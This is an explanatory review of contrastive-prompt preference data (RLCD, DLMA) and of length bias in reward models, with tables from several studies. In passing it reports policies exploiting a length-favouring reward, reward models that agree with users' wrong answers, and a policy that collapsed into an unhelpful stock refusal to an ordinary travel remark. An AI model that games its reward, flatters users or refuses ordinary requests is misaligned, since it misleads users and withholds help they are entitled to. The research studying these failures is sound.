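Yang and colleagues present RLCD as giving up pairs whose responses are close in quality in exchange for more accurate labels. Suppose a judge labels 100 pairs and gets 60 right. The 40 wrong labels cancel out 40 of the right ones, leaving a net 20 right. With 80 right and 20 wrong, the net is 60, which is three times as much usable signal from the same number of pairs.

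This count ignores that some pairs are more informative than others. A reward model can distinguish a polite refusal from an enthusiastic endorsement by a few words. During reinforcement learning, it has to rank responses that one policy wrote to the same prompt, which differ much less. Training only on easy pairs may prepare it poorly for this task.

To measure the labels' accuracy, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human preference data and checked how often it agreed with each method's labels. The table adds the net number of right labels per 100 pairs.

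| Task | Model that wrote the responses | AI feedback: labels right | Net per 100 | RLCD: labels right | Net per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | LLaMA-7B | 44% | −12 | 54% | 8 |
| Harmlessness | LLaMA-30B | 46% | −8 | 60% | 20 |
| Helpfulness | LLaMA-7B | 56% | 12 | 68% | 36 |
| Helpfulness | LLaMA-30B | 66% | 32 | 74% | 48 |

RLCD's labels were more accurate throughout, but many were still wrong. On harmlessness at 7B, they were barely more accurate than chance. The separate reward model also makes mistakes, which would pull all of these figures toward 50% if they were random.

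### A simple model of the trade

An appendix to the RLCD paper analyzes the trade-off in a simplified setting. Each response has a true quality on a single scale, and the qualities of responses from any one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The judge perceives each quality with a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the response that looks better.

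For two responses to the same prompt, this judge is right 75% of the time. It is wrong only when its error favours the worse response and is larger than the true difference. Each of these conditions holds half the time. On hard pairs, where the true qualities are within 0.2 of each other, the judge is right 52.8% of the time.

RLCD doesn't use the judge. Its accuracy depends on $\Delta$, the difference between the average qualities under the two prompts:

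$$P(\text{label right}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With identical prompts, $\Delta$ is 0 and the labels are right half the time. At a $\Delta$ of about 0.95, RLCD matches the judge's 75%, and at 3 it reaches 98%. By then nearly all the pairs are easy. Only about 1% of them have qualities within 0.2 of each other, compared with 11% for AI feedback.

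Even on the few hard pairs that remain at a $\Delta$ of 3, RLCD's labels are right 57.4% of the time, more often than the judge's. For two responses whose qualities differ by $d$, the odds that the better one came from the positive prompt are $e^{d\Delta}$, so the same small difference in quality gives higher odds when the two prompts are further apart. If $d$ is 0.1 and $\Delta$ is 3, the odds are $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35 to 1, which is a probability of 57%.

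The calculation assumes that the prompts change only quality and that the judge is fairly poor, with random errors. The real LLaMA judges did even worse than assumed. Yang and colleagues conclude that the descriptions should become milder as models grow, because larger models probably vary less in quality under a single prompt and the pairs would otherwise be trivial. However, their own experiments used the same descriptions at 7B and 30B.

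Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, describe the cost of RLCD in terms of which responses the reward model gets to see. They compare how often a pair turns up in RLCD's data with how often it would turn up if the model answered the plain prompt twice:

$$\frac{p(a \mid x, I_+)\; p(b \mid x, I_-)}{p(a \mid x)\; p(b \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $I_+$ and $I_-$ are the positive and negative instructions. Ideally the ratio would be 1 for every pair. If each response is ten times as likely under its instruction as under the plain prompt, the ratio is 100, and much of the reward model's training data is text that the policy would rarely produce. The analysis leaves out part of the problem because it assumes that RLCD's labels are correct, while the accuracies in the table show that some are wrong. Shen and colleagues propose sampling one ordinary response and then asking the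 model to improve or spoil it in named respects, so that only one of the two responses is unusual. When PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 wrote the data, this method produced more accurate reward models than the other synthetic methods they tried.

### Results at 7B and 30B

The main experiments compared RLCD with three alternatives: LLaMA-7B without further training, AI feedback modelled on Constitutional AI, and context distillation, which here meant SFT on only the responses from the positive prompts. The policy was always LLaMA-7B. In one set of runs, LLaMA-7B also generated the training responses and, for AI feedback, judged them. In the other set, LLaMA-30B did both.

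For each comparison, human raters assessed 200 pairs of outputs on an eight-point scale, and GPT-4 chose the better output in 1,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues rescaled the human ratings so that the two methods' scores add up to 9, which makes 4.5 a tie. Each cell below gives RLCD's human score, then the share of pairs in which GPT-4 chose RLCD's output. On the harmlessness prompts, raters also assessed helpfulness, because many of the descriptions specified both.

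| RLCD against | Source of training data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7B | 5.44 / 82.8% | 5.30 / 77.0% | 6.52 / 90.7% | 6.02 / 76.0% |
| AI feedback | 7B | 5.62 / 84.8% | 4.64 / 71.0% | 5.88 / 85.4% | 5.97 / 78.5% |
| Context distillation | 7B | 4.51 / 69.7% | 4.69 / 67.7% | 5.73 / 89.5% | 5.67 / 71.8% |
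| Untrained model | 30B | 5.59 / 78.9% | 5.45 / 78.3% | 6.42 / 81.3% | 5.03 / 55.7% |
| AI feedback | 30B | 4.71 / 60.3% | 4.50 / 55.3% | 4.51 / 47.8% | 4.76 / 35.9% |
| Context distillation | 30B | 4.80 / 64.5% | 4.88 / 69.3% | 5.72 / 74.9% | 5.78 / 62.2% |

With data from the 7B model, RLCD beat AI feedback by a wide margin on all three tasks. With data from the 30B model, human raters saw almost no difference between the two methods. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, an average over 200 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.14, and all four human scores against AI feedback at 30B would be within two standard errors of a tie. GPT-4 preferred AI feedback on outlines by 64.1% to 35.9%, while the human raters leaned slightly toward RLCD. GPT-4 agreed with the humans on only 59% of the outlines both assessed, so neither result is reliable.

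Better AI feedback explains only part of the narrowing. On outlines, RLCD's advantage over the untrained model fell from 6.02 to 5.03 when the 30B model supplied the data, and it also fell in GPT-4's evaluations. This may be because the descriptions were left unchanged, and the 30B model could have followed them closely enough to make the pairs too easy. Yang and colleagues sum up the 30B results in their conference slides as "Still equal or better", which is true of the human ratings but not of GPT-4's.

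Human raters gave RLCD 4.51 for harmlessness at 7B, against 4.49 for context distillation. They therefore saw no clear benefit from adding negative prompts, a reward model and PPO to plain SFT on the good responses. GPT-4 preferred RLCD by more than two to one on the same task, and human raters gave it a modest lead at 30B. RLCD did much better than context distillation on helpfulness and outlines, but its responses there were also far longer, which may account for some of the gain.

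### Why the small judge failed

Yang and colleagues also tested the reward models on 2,000 pairs with human labels. On harmlessness with 7B data, the reward model trained with AI feedback matched the human label on 35.6% of pairs and RLCD's matched it on 52.4%. With 30B data, the figures were 45.7% and 55.9%. The gaps on helpfulness were smaller, at 60.6% against 64.4% with 7B data and 66.2% against 66.7% with 30B data.

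Random mistakes cannot explain a score of 35.6%, which is well below chance. Reversing every preference of that reward model would have produced 64.4% agreement with people, more than RLCD's reward model achieved. The judge must have made a consistent mistake, which the simplified model leaves out. One explanation from the RLCD paper is that a small model, asked which response is less harmful, may pick the more harmful one because of the word "harmful". The labelling principles also asked for some helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

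However, a reward model's agreement with people was a poor guide to the quality of the final policy. At 7B, RLCD's reward model agreed with human harmlessness labels hardly more often than chance, yet raters clearly preferred the policy trained with it to the untrained model. At 30B, AI feedback also produced a fairly harmless policy, even though its reward model agreed with people less than half the time. Errors and biases in the human labels may be part of the reason.

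The judges in this comparison were at a disadvantage relative to those of Bai and colleagues, who had used models with well over 10 billion parameters and put worked examples in the judge's prompt. Yang and colleagues left the examples out of their main experiments so that neither method would have any. When they added examples, the judges' agreement on harmlessness rose to 40.6% at 7B and to 57.0% at 30B, slightly above RLCD. GPT-4 then rated the 30B policy trained with AI feedback more harmless than RLCD's, by 57.9% to 42.1%, but less helpful by almost the same margin. That policy had collapsed to a stock reply. When a user mentioned taking a flight from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologised and said it wasn't sure how it could help.

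Further experiments at 7B ruled out some other explanations for RLCD's lead. Replacing the judge's soft labels with hard ones made little difference. Sampling both responses under the positive prompt didn't help AI feedback either: GPT-4 still preferred RLCD by 81.2% to 18.8% on harmlessness and by 89.9% to 10.1% on helpfulness. Yang and colleagues conclude that the contrast between the prompts matters, not the wording of the positive one. But with a judge this weak, better responses might not have led to a better model, so the test doesn't show how much contrast would add with a competent judge.

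Adding some human labels closed much of the gap between the two methods. When people had labelled 20% of the pairs in each method's data, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose RLCD's output fell from 84.8% to 68.9% on harmlessness and from 85.4% to 55.8% on helpfulness.

### The same responses with a judge's labels

RLCD differs from AI feedback in how it produces responses and in how it labels them. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues kept the responses from the opposite prompts but had the judge relabel them. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the original version, which labels each response by the prompt that produced it, over the relabeled one.

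| Model that wrote and relabelled the responses | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 86.0% | 75.8% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 54.6% | 53.2% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

At 7B, the judge's labels ruined the data. A model of that size could write a good and a bad response on request but could not tell afterwards which was which. At 30B, the labels assigned by construction were only slightly better on harmlessness, and the judge's labels were clearly better on outlines. The outline result is very close to the 35.9% that RLCD scored against ordinary AI feedback on that task. This suggests that RLCD's weak result on outlines came from its labels rather than its responses, perhaps because the outline prompts matched so loosely.

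At any scale, labeling pairs by construction avoids having a judge read both responses in a single prompt, which takes extra computation and becomes harder with long texts.

### Against stronger judges

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested RLCD on larger models or with DPO, and that other prompts might change the results. Judges have since become much better, and the simplified model gives an idea of how this affects the comparison between RLCD and AI feedback. If the judge's error shrinks from 1 to 0.25, its accuracy rises from 75% to 92% on ordinary pairs and reaches 61% on hard pairs, where accurate labels are most needed. That is above RLCD's 57.4%, so RLCD no longer has better labels on hard pairs to make up for having about a ninth as many of them.

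Later experiments point in the same direction, though not uniformly. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used LLaMA-3.3-70B as the judge, had it reason before choosing, and showed it each pair in both orders. The paper measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policy to its untrained version. With Gemma 2B as the policy, RLCD scored 83% on harmlessness, 87% on helpfulness and 77% on summaries, compared with 83%, 86% and 80% for this form of AI feedback. With LLaMA-3-8B, AI feedback was ahead on harmlessness, 88% to 85%. RLCD did a little better than a simpler form of AI feedback closer to the 2022 recipe. Most of these gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

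Lin and colleagues also found that even the 70B judge made more mistakes on pairs that human labellers had been unsure about. They therefore combined the two kinds of data, training the reward model first on RLCD's easy pairs, then on pairs of one steered and one ordinary response, and finally on ordinary pairs labelled by the judge. On Gemma 2B, this raised the harmlessness figure from 83% to 92% and the helpfulness figure to 93%. Other measures for sorting pairs by difficulty reached up to 90% on harmlessness, so the order of training seems to matter a good deal, wherever the pairs come from.

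Opposite prompts looked better than AI feedback, at least for helpfulness, in a test in *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Yi-34B-Chat wrote the responses and judged the ones used for AI feedback, and Yi-6B-Chat was trained on the pairs with DPO. The scores are win rates against the researchers' own method, so 50 is a tie. On helpfulness, RLCD scored 47.2, well above AI feedback (34.5) and the untrained model (36.0). On harmlessness, it scored 35.9, far below AI feedback (49.5) and even the untrained model (48.4). A second table in the paper gives the untrained model's two scores under the opposite headings, so it is unclear which attribute suffered. Either way, training on labels by construction improved one attribute and damaged the other, slightly or severely.

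That study also checked 200 of the pairs from opposite prompts. GPT-4's judgments matched 75.5% of the labels, and those of PairRM, a publicly available reward model, matched 56.5%. Prompting the model to reason about what would make an answer good or bad before writing it raised these figures to 91.5% and 85.5%. So fixed descriptions such as "helpful, harmless" are a fairly crude way to produce a contrast, and part of RLCD's label noise is avoidable.

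*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) reused the pairs that Yang and colleagues had released. Pace and colleagues trained reward models with 11 billion parameters on human preference data plus synthetic pairs. RLCD's pairs helped less than pairs made by sampling 64 responses from the policy's starting model and taking the best and the worst. Pace and colleagues attribute this to RLCD's unusual responses, which don't resemble what the policy writes during reinforcement learning. However, their own method had an advantage because a model trained on human labels picked the best and worst responses.

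Another objection is to Yang and colleagues' argument that the chosen responses need not be very good as long as they contrast with the rejected ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen responses is the main influence on DPO's results, and that a larger contrast helps mostly because it tends to bring better chosen responses. Both claims can be true if the importance of quality depends on the training algorithm. RLCD's original version used the pairs only to train a reward model, then used PPO to optimize the policy for high reward, which could produce responses better than any in the data. DPO trains the policy on the pairs themselves, so mediocre chosen responses limit it more.

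Model developers have taken up parts of the idea. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes having models write responses that follow or violate written principles, and using these responses for SFT and preference data. The report does not test this step separately, so it shows only that the technique was used for a family of models with up to 72 billion parameters.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a one-sided version for safety training, in which only the chosen response is steered. A system prompt leads the model to refuse an unsafe request, and this refusal is paired with the model's ordinary answer as the rejected response. The developers also tried refusals written by people, but the model assigned that text low probability, and training on it caused excessive refusals and the loss of other abilities. Steering helped here because it produced a chosen response in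 the model's own style. A better judge would not provide one if the model never refused without the system prompt.

When the model produces both good and bad responses without steering, a strong judge can find them. For the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), developers sampled four responses per prompt, scored them with the open model gpt-oss-120b, and paired the highest with the lowest. They left out pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. In the simplified model, two random responses differ in quality by 1.13 on average, while the best and worst of four differ by 2.06. Selection widens the gap much as opposite prompts do, but both responses still come from the prompt the model will actually receive.

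## How much of RLCD's gain is longer responses

Some of RLCD's gain on helpfulness may come from its longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the benefit of preference training in general comes from length. It used three datasets, including RLCD's 40,000 helpfulness pairs. The other two had human labels. For WebGPT, annotators compared answers to open-ended questions, and for Stack, Stack Exchange users voted on answers to technical questions.

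For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then a policy with PPO, using models based on LLaMA-7B. They compared the policies on 500 new prompts per dataset, using twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. They started PPO from a model that had already been through SFT, whereas Yang and colleagues started from the plain pretrained model, so the study tests RLCD's pairs but does not exactly repeat the original experiment.

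### Comparing responses of similar length

With RLCD's pairs, PPO raised the mean response length from 59 to 94 tokens. If a reward model gives long responses higher scores, this change alone raises the reward, even if the policy writes no better at any given length. To separate the two effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses from before and after PPO into groups 20 tokens wide. They then calculated how much the mean reward had changed within each group and averaged these changes:

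$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of responses in group $b$, counting both models, and $N$ is the total number of responses.

For example, suppose short responses have a mean reward of 1.0 and long ones have a mean of 2.0. Before training, 80% of responses are short, so the overall mean is 1.2. After training, 80% are long and the mean for each group has risen by 0.1, so the overall mean is $0.2 \times 1.1 + 0.8 \times 2.1 = 1.9$. The overall mean has risen by 0.7, but comparing responses of similar length shows a gain of only 0.1, a seventh of the total. The rest comes from writing long responses more often.

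| | RLCD | WebGPT | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Construction | Human comparisons | User votes |
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 63.1% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | 59 → 94 | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 |
| Reward gain | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Non-length gain | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 27% | 2% | 53% |

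About a quarter of the reward gain on RLCD was independent of length. This figure is approximate because another table in the paper implies a total gain of 1.1 instead of 0.94. The share was much smaller on WebGPT, which has human labels, so a strong length effect is not limited to datasets whose labels are set by how the responses were generated. The share was larger on Stack, perhaps because its responses were already near the length limit before PPO and could not get much longer.

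The method works best when the two models' responses overlap in length, but on WebGPT and Stack they hardly overlapped. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 19% for RLCD, 15% for WebGPT and 57% for Stack.

The measure counts any gain that comes with extra words as a length effect, even when those words are useful. In one RLCD conversation, a user making Italian ice at home asked whether an ice shaver was necessary. Before PPO, the model recommended one and explained that it makes fine shavings. After PPO, it added that a blender or food processor would also work, which is helpful, and that over-processed ice may become "too frozen", which is doubtful. The measure also uses only the reward model's scores, so it can't show how much of the human raters' preference for RLCD was due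 to length.

### How the reward model learned to favour length

It is hard to write two prompts whose responses differ only in helpfulness. A model tends to write more when asked for a helpful response than when asked for an unhelpful one, so the label favors longer responses as well as more helpful ones.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a seemingly modest bias, such as a preference for the longer response in 63.1% of pairs. A reward model trained on such pairs with relative length as its only input would learn to score the longer response $\log(0.631/0.369)$, or about 0.54, higher. With the KL coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the longer response by $e^{0.54/0.04}$, which is more than half a million. PPO moves toward that policy but stops long before reaching it.

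The reward model trained on RLCD's pairs learned more than length. It picked the chosen response in 80% of held-out pairs, whereas always picking the longer one would have been right 63.1% of the time. However, this accuracy is measured against RLCD's own labels, so it shows how well the reward model could tell which prompt had produced a response, not how well it recognised helpfulness. Its scores also followed length closely, with an average correlation of 0.67 among eight responses to the same prompt.

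To see how this happened, Singhal and colleagues trained the reward models for five passes through the data and recorded how confidently they ordered each pair. For most pairs, the score difference stayed near zero. When the models ordered a pair confidently, whether correctly or not, they usually gave the longer response the higher score. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the models learned about length from a small number of easy pairs and relied on it for the rest. RLCD produces easy pairs by design, although its reward model seemed to learn more from other features than WebGPT's did.

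### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored the content of the response:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest at a target length $L$, set to 120 tokens for the RLCD prompts. A response of 59 tokens earns 0.49, and one of 98 tokens earns 0.82. The experiments also included a method without training, which samples eight responses from the starting model and keeps the longest.

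| Method, on the RLCD prompts | Mean length in tokens | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 94 | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 98 | 64% |
| PPO with the length reward and no KL penalty | 163 | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 117 | 52% |

With 500 comparisons, these win rates have a standard error of about two percentage points, so the learned reward and the length reward performed equally well. The same was true on WebGPT (58% against 56%) and Stack (58% against 59%). A win rate against the starting model is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned to be helpful from RLCD's pairs, because a reward that used no pairs did just as well. The two policies may still have improved in different ways, and the simulated annotators might have preferred one of them in a direct comparison, which Singhal and colleagues did not run.

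The simulated annotators may also favor longer responses, which could have inflated both win rates. But length alone can't explain the results. The longest of eight samples averaged 117 tokens, more than the responses of either successful policy, and won only 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains why training for length worked better. Repetitive padding would move the policy far from the starting model and incur a large penalty, so the policy may learn to add description instead. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the poor result without the penalty. Training for length may therefore have made the responses somewhat more informative, even though the reward didn't measure informativeness.

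These experiments don't show how much length contributed to RLCD's lead over AI feedback, because Singhal and colleagues trained no policy with AI feedback. They also provide little evidence about RLCD's results on harmlessness. When the researchers trained a reward model on human labels for harmlessness, its scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and PPO did not make the responses longer. A short refusal is often harmless, so length is less likely to explain gains on that task.

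### Attempts to remove the bias

Singhal and colleagues tried to limit length at several stages of training. The simplest remedies changed only PPO, by strengthening the KL penalty, penalizing length or rescaling the rewards. They also tried excluding long responses from the updates, but the reward then did not rise on RLCD.

Three other remedies changed the reward model's training data. Length balancing removed pairs until, for any difference in length, the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter. Data augmentation added pairs in which the rejected response to a prompt was preferred to a response to a different prompt, to train the reward model to favor relevant responses. Truncation removed roughly half of the pairs, those that an earlier reward model had confidently ordered correctly.

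| Remedy, on RLCD | Correlation of reward with length | Mean length in tokens | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 0.67 | 97 | 43% |
| Length penalty | 0.67 | 72 | 44% |
| Rescaled rewards | 0.67 | 82 | 41% |
| Length balancing | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| Data augmentation | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| Truncation | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

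The first three remedies used the standard reward model, so their rows show the same correlation. Every policy wrote longer responses than the starting model, and none beat standard PPO. Annotators may have been biased toward longer responses, which would have hurt the policies with shorter ones. That bias cannot explain why the data augmentation policy lost, since it wrote the longest responses.

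In length-balanced data, picking the longer response no longer predicts the label. Yet balancing RLCD's data reduced the correlation between reward and length surprisingly little, from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack, balancing reduced it from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy wrote shorter responses than the starting model and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, close to guessing.

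Singhal and colleagues attribute the length bias that remains on RLCD to the reward model's reliance on easy features. Some of the bias may instead be legitimate, because a response with several suggestions may be more helpful than one with a single suggestion, and it takes more words. A reward model trained on balanced pairs could still give higher scores to responses with more suggestions, and its scores would then rise with length. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

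The increase in length also depends on the training algorithm. With DPO, the mean length on RLCD rose from 59 to 68 tokens, a quarter of the increase under PPO. On WebGPT, DPO raised it from 100 to 164. Larger reward models, with 13 billion parameters, were only slightly more accurate on the three datasets, so Singhal and colleagues did not expect size alone to solve the problem.

Also in October 2023, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, reported a length bias in a reward model trained on Anthropic's human-labelled pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. To reduce it, they trained a second, much smaller reward model alongside the main one, adding noise to its input so that it would learn mostly about length and little about meaning. The two models predicted the labels together in training, so that the smaller one would account for much of the effect of length. PPO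 then used the main model alone. Its scores depended less on length than those of the standard reward model.

### Reward models in 2026

Later reward models show that correcting for length bias can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available reward models. One was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and the other four were newer and at or near the top of a public ranking. For each of several primary-school maths problems, they prepared a concise correct answer, a long-winded version of it and a wrong answer. The concise answers averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the long-winded ones 477. A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or long-winded.

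All five reward models failed this test, but their biases ran in different directions. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but it usually preferred a long-winded correct answer to a wrong one. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and more often preferred a concise wrong answer to a long-winded correct one. A reward model may reasonably mark down a 477-word solution to a simple problem, but it should still score that solution above a wrong answer. The newer models' developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

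They also propose a repair that requires no retraining. It first finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long-winded answers from concise ones. If $\mathbf{p}$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, the repair removes the part of each activation $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it before the model computes its score:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

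On a separate benchmark, this reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. Average general accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model chose among 64 responses to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Both figures are far below the RLCD reward model's 0.67, although the two studies used different prompts and policies. The repair was less successful against other biases, such as a tendency to agree with users who suggest a wrong answer.

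Removing a length bias can also make another problem worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model using GRPO and one of the reward models from the previous study. In some runs they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. As they strengthened the penalty, the mean response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a factual question test, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. One likely reason for the greater confidence is that expressing doubt takes extra words, which the penalty discourages.

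Most tests of a reward model would miss such a side effect because they use a fixed set of responses. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, includes a benchmark of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting. This tests whether a reward model scores the shorter response higher when people prefer it, but a policy trained with that reward model will write different responses from those in the benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on fixed responses can reliably show whether a bias has disappeared or moved elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. They recommend also examining the responses that a policy writes after training, including their length, confidence and agreement with users. They reviewed 30 published studies of remedies, and none reported enough to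 rule out such a shift.

Remedies for length bias in DPO can overcorrect too. *BA-DPO* (2026) compares several of them on human-labelled pairs. One, R-DPO, removed 77–89% of the extra length that ordinary DPO had added, but it also reversed the bias, making the policy lean toward the shorter of two responses. The correct length is not obvious, because people sometimes have good reasons to prefer the longer response.

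### Filtering pairs by length

Some developers now limit the length difference within preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a bias towards longer responses both in pairs judged by a GPT model, which tended to prefer them, and in pairs labelled by the size of the model that wrote each response, because larger models write more. For ordinary and multi-turn chat, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They did not apply this limit to the other pairs, because longer responses improved results on reasoning tasks. They chose the limit by training on datasets with different cut-offs and comparing performance and length.

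Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, instead limit the ratio of the two lengths to 1.5. They apply this limit to the final answers. Their models reason before answering, and the length of that reasoning legitimately varies because users can ask for more or less of it. They also instruct the judge not to mark a response down for these differences.

The two rules treat short and long responses differently. A pair of responses with 40 and 70 tokens passes the 100-token limit but fails the ratio test, while a pair with 1,000 and 1,300 tokens fails the limit but passes the ratio test. RLCD's responses averaged only 45 tokens, so a 100-token limit would probably remove few of its pairs. Neither rule balances the data as Singhal and colleagues did, because neither depends on which response is longer. If every chosen response were 40% longer than the rejected one, all the pairs would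 still pass the LLM-jp-4 filter.

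## DLMA and scoring by probability under opposite prompts

RLCD always labels the response from the positive prompt as preferred, even when the negative prompt happens to produce a better one. Liu, Bai and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Apple introduced Direct Large Model Alignment (DLMA), which tries to detect these cases, in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (February 2024). As in RLCD, a model writes responses under two opposite prompts. DLMA then uses the same two prompts to score each pair.

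In one example from the DLMA paper, a user asks for the easiest way to make someone cry. Under the positive prompt, the model's answer was to tell the person that you never loved them. Under the negative prompt, its answer was to cut onions. RLCD would label the first answer as better, but DLMA gave the pair a score of −6.0, which suggests that this label is wrong.

### The probability-ratio score

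A language model can compute the probability of any text under any prompt, including text that it wrote under a different one. For a question $q$, let $a_1$ be the response written under the positive prompt $p_+$ and $a_2$ the response written under the negative prompt $p_-$. The score is

$$R(q, a_1, a_2) = \log \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-, q)} - \log \frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-, q)}$$

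where $\pi$ is the model before preference training. Suppose the first response has a log-probability of −40 under the positive prompt and −46 under the negative one. The difference is 6, so the response is about 400 times as probable under the positive prompt. If the second response has log-probabilities of −52 and −50, its difference is −2, and the score of the pair is 6 − (−2) = 8. The first response is also more probable than the second under either prompt, but this doesn't affect the score, which depends only on how much each probability changes between the prompts.

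A score of 8 means the odds are $e^8$, or about 3,000 to 1, that the first response came from the positive prompt and the second from the negative one. A perfectly trained RLCD reward model would give the same score difference. DLMA calculates it directly, which avoids the errors of a trained reward model. Like RLCD's labels, though, the score reflects every difference between the prompts, not only harmfulness.

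The score also depends on length. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, for a similar reward, that a sum of log-probabilities grows in magnitude with the number of tokens and that averaging over tokens corrects this. DLMA uses the sum. If each token is on average 5% more probable under the positive prompt, a 50-token response contributes about 2.5 to the score and a 200-token response about 10.

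### The assumption behind the score

Liu and colleagues justify the score by assuming that a token leading toward a harmless reply is more probable under the positive prompt than under the negative one. For example, if a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the model's reply begins with "That is", the token "not" should be more probable under the positive prompt, and "good" more probable under the negative one.

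The formal version is stricter. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to express the probability that a token improves the response, and again to express how strongly the token favours the positive prompt. It then requires the two probabilities to be equal, which gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(a^{(i)} \mid p_+, q, a_{<i})}{\pi(a^{(i)} \mid p_-, q, a_{<i})} = r(a_{\le i}) - r(a_{<i})$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the $i$th token and $r$ is the true quality of the response up to that point. Adding up these equations over all the tokens cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the quality of the finished response minus that of an empty one. The empty response is the same for $a_1$ and $a_2$, so it cancels too, and $R$ equals the difference in quality between the two responses.

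The derivation is sound, but it assumes nearly what it concludes, applied to one token at a time. Liu and colleagues concede that this assumption may be a little strong. They expect it to hold mainly for text the model wrote itself, because text from other sources can differ in many ways that affect its probability but not its harmfulness.

### The score in the DPO loss

DLMA trains the policy with DPO and subtracts a multiple of the score inside the loss:

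$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_1 \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_1 \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_2 \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_2 \mid q)} - \beta_1 \,\mathrm{clamp}(R, -40, 40)\right)$$

The clamp limits scores to between −40 and 40. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\beta_1$ to 0.2, so a score of 8 subtracts 1.6. The implied chance that the chosen response wins then starts at $\sigma(-1.6)$, or 17%, instead of 50%. It reaches 50% only when the policy has raised the odds of $a_1$ against $a_2$ by a factor of $e^{16}$, about 9 million. In long responses, small changes to each token's probability are enough to produce this increase.

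A negative score weakens the label but doesn't reverse it. In the example about making someone cry, the score of −6.0 adds 1.2, so the implied chance starts at 77%. The initial gradient is less than half that of ordinary DPO (0.23 against 0.50), but training still favours the crueller answer. DLMA therefore keeps RLCD's labels and uses the model's probabilities to decide how strongly to train on them.

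### Scores against written verdicts

Liu and colleagues compared the score with written verdicts from a judge that reads both responses and names the less harmful one. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with human labels for harm, and also had people label 1,000 pairs that the model wrote under opposite prompts. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human labels.

| Method | Pairs from opposite prompts | Original pairs in the dataset |
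|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, written verdict | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, probability score | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, written verdict | 60.6% | 53.9% |
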